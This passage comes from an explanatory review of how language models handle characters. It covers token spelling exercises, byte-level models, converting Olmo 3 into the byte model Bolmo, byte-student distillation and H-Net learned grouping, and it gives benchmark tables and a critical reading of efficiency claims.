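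The test task was Chinese spelling correction, where the model had to give the position of each wrong character and the character that should replace it. All three versions in the table are fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Positions that match the named character | Fully correct sentences | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction only | 79.5% | 69.6% | 52.6 GPU hours |
| With token exercises | 84.7% | 70.7% | 56.7 GPU hours |
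| With token and sentence exercises | 87.5% | 72.4% | 99.0 GPU hours |

The exercises helped the model locate characters more than they helped it correct whole sentences. Most of the gain in locating characters came from the token exercises, which added little training time.

Xu and colleagues also mixed the token exercises into the instruction tuning of Llama 3.1 8B. Averaged over eight test sets in seven languages, accuracy rose from 34.6% to 38.6% at counting a given character, from 24.5% to 31.6% at giving a sentence's length, and from 9.3% to 18.7% at counting distinct characters. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge benchmarks stayed the same. The model still got most of the counting questions wrong after being trained to spell every suitable token in its vocabulary, so learning to spell tokens is not enough for counting characters reliably.

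### Reading bytes and grouping them

The second approach starts from bytes. Wang and colleagues found that byte models predicted text better than subword models with the same number of parameters, but worse than subword models trained with the same amount of computation.

A byte model can easily avoid some of the extra work when it writes text. Many bytes are almost certain once a word has begun, so a small model can draft several bytes and the large model can check them in one pass. In a simulation with 200-million-parameter draft models, a billion-parameter byte model accepted 9.53 bytes per pass, and a comparable subword model accepted 9.52. The byte model would therefore need about as many passes as the subword model, but it would still have to process every byte.

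Grouping neighbouring bytes reduces the amount of processing. A small network reads the bytes, and the model combines each group into one vector. A much larger network processes these vectors, and another small network turns the results back into bytes. The table shows how several models divide bytes into groups. The first four descriptions follow *Disentangling Language Modeling and Boundaries* (2026), and the last follows *From Bytes to Ideas* (Videau, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 2025).

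| Model | How it groups bytes |
|---|---|
| ByT5 | No groups |
| BLT | By how uncertain the next byte is |
| H-Net | By boundaries that it learns along with the rest of the task |
| Bolmo | By imitating an existing subword tokeniser |
| Autoregressive U-Net | Into words, then pairs of words, then up to four words |

### Converting an existing model to bytes

Training a competitive byte model from scratch is expensive. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) instead converted existing subword models into byte models, a process they call byteification. *Nature* published the study in October 2026 as *Retrofitting language models to operate over bytes*. The figures here come from the preprint.

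The larger model, Bolmo 7B, keeps the main layers of Olmo 3 7B, an open subword model, and adds small byte-level networks before and after them. It also keeps Olmo's embedding table, and each byte's vector includes the embedding of the longest subword token that ends at that byte. With the toy vocabulary, the vector for the "w" in "lowest" would include the embedding of "low", and the vector for the final "t" would include the embedding of "est".

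To decide whether a group ends at a byte, the model compares that byte's vector with the next one:

boundary score = ½ (1 − cos(W_q eₜ₊₁, W_k eₜ))

Here eₜ is the vector of byte t after the first small network, W_q and W_k are learned matrices, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two resulting vectors. The group ends at byte t if the score is above a threshold. Looking one byte ahead helps the model imitate subword boundaries, which also depend on later text. For example, a token ends after the r in "Hello Wor!" but not in "Hello World!". When the model generates text, the next byte doesn't exist yet, so the last network predicts each byte together with whether a group ends there.

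Training has two stages:

1. **Imitation.** The main layers stay fixed while the new parts learn to reproduce the subword model's boundaries, internal vectors and token probabilities. This takes 9.8 billion tokens of text.
2. **Joint training.** The whole model trains on another 39.3 billion tokens, which lets the main layers adapt to the byte-level input.

Minixhofer and colleagues say the conversion takes less than 1% of a typical pre-training budget, and *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), LMU Munich's announcement of the *Nature* paper, gives the same figure. The table compares the converted model with the original and with BLT, a byte model trained from scratch. CUTE is the English spelling benchmark mentioned earlier, and EXECUTE tests similar skills in other languages.

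| Benchmark | Bolmo 7B | Olmo 3 7B | BLT 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUTE | 78.6 | 56.9 | 52.3 |
| EXECUTE | 71.6 | 55.1 | 46.3 |
| Code | 40.7 | 39.5 | 31.6 |
| Mathematics | 48.9 | 55.3 | 15.7 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 65.5 | 66.3 | 49.0 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 75.8 | 77.7 | 56.6 |
| Answering in free text | 70.9 | 72.4 | 68.4 |

The converted model kept most of the original model's general ability, with the largest loss in mathematics. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to the further training rather than to the switch to bytes.

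Reading bytes accounts for only part of the 21.7-point gain on CUTE. BLT and two other byte models of similar size all scored below Olmo 3, which reads subwords. Bolmo's training text also included 75 million tokens of CUTE-style exercises, chosen not to overlap with the test. Bolmo still did better on characters than a version of Olmo 3 further trained on the same text, so reading bytes seems to have made the exercises more effective.

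The smaller Bolmo 1B shows the same pattern. It scored 60.0 on CUTE, compared with 27.5 for the subword model it came from. The two models had nearly the same average over a wider set of benchmarks.

Efficiency depends on how long the groups are. Bolmo 7B becomes faster than Olmo 3 7B when its groups average about 6.6 bytes, which is about one and a half times the average length of Olmo's tokens in the training text (about 4.4 bytes). Minixhofer and colleagues were able to train versions with longer groups, though accuracy fell gradually as the groups grew. A subword model can't lengthen its tokens so freely, because longer tokens require a larger vocabulary, and scoring every entry eventually takes up most of the computation.

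### Teaching a byte model with a subword model

A large subword model can also be the teacher for a small byte model in distillation, where the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for what comes next. This is difficult because the teacher's probabilities are for tokens and the student's are for bytes.

*Breaking the Token Ceiling* (Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and the University of Washington, converts the teacher's token probabilities into byte probabilities for the student by adding up the probabilities of all tokens that start with the same bytes. In the paper's example, the text so far is "Tiram", and the teacher gives the next token a probability of 0.5 for "isu", 0.125 for "isk" and 0.125 for "is". After "is", the student needs probabilities for the next byte. But if the teacher's token was "is", that token has already ended, and finding out what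 follows would require running the teacher again.

Two methods need only one run. The approximate method drops the token that has ended and rescales the rest. The exact method adds an end-of-token marker, which the student also learns to predict.

| Next symbol after "is" | Approximate method | Exact method |
|---|---|---|
| u | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| k | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| End of token | | 0.17 |

The teacher was Llama 3 8B, and the students had about 1.3 billion parameters in their layers. Students that used subword tokens did best with little training, but their progress soon slowed, while those that used bytes kept improving. Marathe and colleagues extended the fitted curves to estimate the highest average score that each type of student could reach on six benchmarks.

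| Student's tokens | Trained on text only | Trained with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Subwords | 46.0% | 48.4% |
| Bytes | 51.2% | 50.5% (approximate method) |
| Bytes and end-of-token markers | 51.6% | 52.4% (exact method) |

If the curves are right, switching to bytes matters more than the teacher does. But none of these scores was measured. The exact byte student would need about 5.5 trillion bytes of text just to reach the subword student's ceiling of 48.4%, and the experiments stopped at 1 trillion.

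The paper also reports that the byte student needs about a sixth as much text as the subword student. This figure compares the two at equal computation. The byte student uses 6.3 times as much computation on each piece of text, so it gets through about a sixth as much text on the same budget. Needing less text is an advantage when text is scarce, but not when computation is. The byte student would also cost more to run, and a larger subword student might do better for the same money.

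The benchmarks covered science questions, common sense, general knowledge, programming and translation. None tested spelling or counting letters, so the study is evidence about the general ability of byte models, not about their performance on algorithmic tasks.

### Learned groups in H-Nets

Bolmo's groups imitate an existing tokeniser. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025) designed the H-Net to learn its own groups, which depend on the text's content and context. The H-Net can also group in stages. An illustration from Cartesia's *From Tokens to Bytes I* (October 2026) first divides "The end of tokens" into its four words, then into "The end of" and "tokens". Two of the three H-Net authors work at Cartesia, a speech AI company.

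Cartesia reports that, in a controlled comparison, its newer H-Nets with one stage of grouping were up to three to five times as efficient in computation as subword transformers. It also reports that a larger H-Net with two stages outperformed an open 3-billion-parameter transformer while using a tenth of the computation and data. The first comparison is better evidence for learned grouping, because in the second the models differed in the amount of training data as well as in how they read text. The tenfold reduction may therefore have other causes too.

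An efficient model also isn't necessarily good at tasks involving letters. When Minixhofer and colleagues tested the original H-Nets on CUTE, the one-stage version scored 17.4 and the two-stage version scored 24.2, both below the 27.5 of a subword model of similar size. The models were trained on different data, so the test doesn't show that grouping caused the low scores.

### What one position stands for inside a grouped model

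A grouped model's first layers have one position per byte, but its main layers have one position per group. In Bolmo, only the main layers use attention, because the byte-level networks use a variant of the LSTM. Bolmo's attention maps therefore have one column per group, so they can't show attention to individual letters within a group, just as a subword model's maps can't show it within a token. Attention rollout can't trace the weight back to single bytes either, because the byte-level networks have no attention weights.

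Even Bolmo's byte positions don't each represent just one byte, because the model adds subword embeddings at the start. In "lowest", for example, the position of the w already contains information about all of "low".

Learned groups are also harder to predict than tokens. A researcher can list a subword tokeniser's output without running the model, but Bolmo's boundaries depend on its own activations. They match the original tokeniser's for more than 99% of bytes. If the match were exactly 99% and errors were independent, a 30-byte question would have a 26% chance of at least one misplaced boundary. An H-Net has no original tokeniser to compare with. Cartesia lists "in-context tokenization" among the behaviours its models learned, a name that suggests the same string can be grouped differently in different texts.

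Replacing a single letter can move a learned boundary and shift every later position in the main layers, which removes one of the main conveniences of character-level tokenisation. Researchers would have to check that the groups line up before swapping activations between two prompts. A benchmark such as AttentionSpan would need a reference mask for each example, based on the groups the model formed, and a random baseline for each mask.

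Wang and colleagues published attention maps from a byte model without built-in groups, so the maps don't show how attention behaves between learned groups. The model did combine neighbouring bytes by itself. Averaging their vectors was harmless in the later layers but reduced performance when it began earlier, which suggests that the separate byte positions still mattered in the earlier layers.

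Grouped models have one advantage for experiments, because researchers could change the grouping while keeping the text and weights the same. Bolmo's boundaries come from a separate component, and Minixhofer and colleagues already replace them with the original tokeniser's boundaries during the first stage of training. Researchers could similarly give the model the same string twice, once with its normal groups and once with each byte in its own group. Any difference in accuracy or attention would then come from the grouping. The model would first need some training on single-byte groups, or the test would mostly measure the effect of their unfamiliarity.
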